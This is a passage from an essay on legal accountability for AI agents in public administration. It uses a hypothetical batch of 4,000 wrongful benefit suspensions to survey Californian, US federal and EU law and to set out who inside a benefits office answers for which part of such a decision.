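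The two statements are compatible if institutions can answer only because there are people inside them. When a court orders a council to restore a benefit, an official has to restore it. Company law has faced a similar problem, because a British company can have another company as a director, and that company can have a corporate director too. Since 2008, every British company has also needed at least one director who is a natural person, so that there is an individual to hold to account.

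The example of corporate bodies therefore supports a modest version of the claim, that the chain must reach people whom a forum can question and who can change what the organisation does. It doesn't show that a person must decide each case, since a shop is bound by thousands of sales that no director has heard of.

Engin and colleagues want more than this for what they call the non-delegable core, which covers decisions that involve fundamental rights, coercive power, irreversible consequences, or moral judgement that nobody can fully specify in advance. They say a human must take part in making each of these decisions, and that reviewing the results later is not enough. One of their examples is a welfare determination, so the suspensions probably belong in the core.

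They consider the objection that people wrote the rules the software follows, and reply that those people haven't decided cases they didn't anticipate. This reply works well for the claimant whose second address was a hospital, but badly for the 3% pension rise, where there was nothing left to anticipate.

Their account of older governments also weakens the stronger claim. They describe a minister as personally responsible for every decision made under the minister's authority, but the minister was absent from almost all of them. They could reply that a civil servant was present, but then the civil servant exercised judgement and could refuse, while the minister was accountable from a distance. There may be good reasons to keep a person in each decision, but accountability alone doesn't seem to require it.

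### What the law now settles

Recent laws deal mainly with harm and crime. California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* bars defendants who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly caused harm from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Without this rule, according to an analysis for the California Legislature, the developer or user of a system that misdiagnoses a patient or produces defamatory content might claim that the system's independence absolves them.

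Under the statute, a company can't argue that its AI agent acted by itself, but it can still use other defences, including evidence that the agent didn't cause the harm or that nobody could have foreseen it. Part of Matthias's argument therefore still holds. The statute also doesn't apply to the suspensions of 1 July, which were invalid but harmed nobody.

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of June 2026, directs the Attorney General to prioritise enforcing existing federal laws against anyone who uses AI to break into computers, including people who use AI agents to obtain data unlawfully for a criminal purpose. The order creates no new offence, and it targets the person using the agent.

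Baker McKenzie, a law firm, expects American courts generally to hold the people and companies behind an AI agent responsible. It also describes a case in which an online marketplace sued the developer of an AI agent that shopped through customers' accounts. The court provisionally rejected the argument that the agent automatically had the customers' permission to use the site, and ordered the developer to stop the agent from using it. That order is on hold during an appeal. If the reasoning stands, a customer can't authorise an AI agent to do what only the site's owner can allow.

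The U.S. federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 addresses validity directly. Like the model laws on automated contracting, it protects contracts that electronic agents help to form, but only if the agent's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound. Baker McKenzie points out that courts still have to decide when an agent's action is attributable.

The EU's AI Act puts duties on deployers, the organisations that use an AI system. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to grant, reduce or revoke essential benefits. Deployers of high-risk systems must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to competent people with the authority to act, monitor the system and keep its logs. Public bodies must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use such a system.

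These duties don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in The National Law Review, reports that an amendment postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

An office that breaks these rules may face a fine, but the validity of the suspension itself will still depend mostly on national administrative law and the benefits statute.

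### Allocating responsibility for the 4,000 suspensions

The claimant should be able to take all her questions to the benefits office, since it holds the power. Inside the office, different people need to be ready to give different parts of the answer.

| What the office must show | Who prepares the answer | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| It had the power to suspend | Head of the office, with its lawyers | A statute in force that night that allows suspension by computer |
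| The rule was lawful | Manager who adopted it | Legal advice, reasons, and a limit on the number of cases |
| The facts held | Database keepers for their records; the manager for what the office inferred | Signed records, and evidence that a mismatch indicates a move |
| The case fell under the rule | Team that runs the AI agent | Logs, and a list of the interpretations that an official has adopted |
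| It can reverse the suspension | Appeals officer | Authority and write access to restore payments |

If the power expired on 30 June, the first answer fails for all 4,000 suspensions and the office has to restore every payment.

In the case of the claimant with the mistyped postcode, the database keepers can show that they reported their records correctly, so the manager has to explain why a one-letter difference was enough to stop her money. If the statute allows suspension only when someone has moved, the office has no good justification for suspending her. If it allows suspension whenever records disagree, her suspension may be valid, and she will have to pursue the €40 late fee separately.

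The residents of Mill Road have a different complaint, because their addresses agree and the AI agent misread a slash. The team that runs the agent should be able to find every case where it read a slash the same way. If no official adopted that reading, the office can't defend it as part of the rule.

The table leaves out the developer because the developer doesn't have to prove anything to the claimant about the office's power, though its contract should require it to help the team explain the misreading. The table also leaves out the employee who watches the system at night, because they control none of the things the office has to show.

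Since individual appeals can't fix a bad rule, Engin and colleagues call for institutions that can detect and correct patterns across many decisions. In this office, that means giving a senior official the authority and the technical means to reverse the whole batch without waiting for 4,000 appeals.

If the housing office's AI agent has already stopped the claimant's rent support because of the mistake, the correction may also have to reach that office. The benefits office has to report the mistake, and someone at the housing office needs the power to restart the payments.
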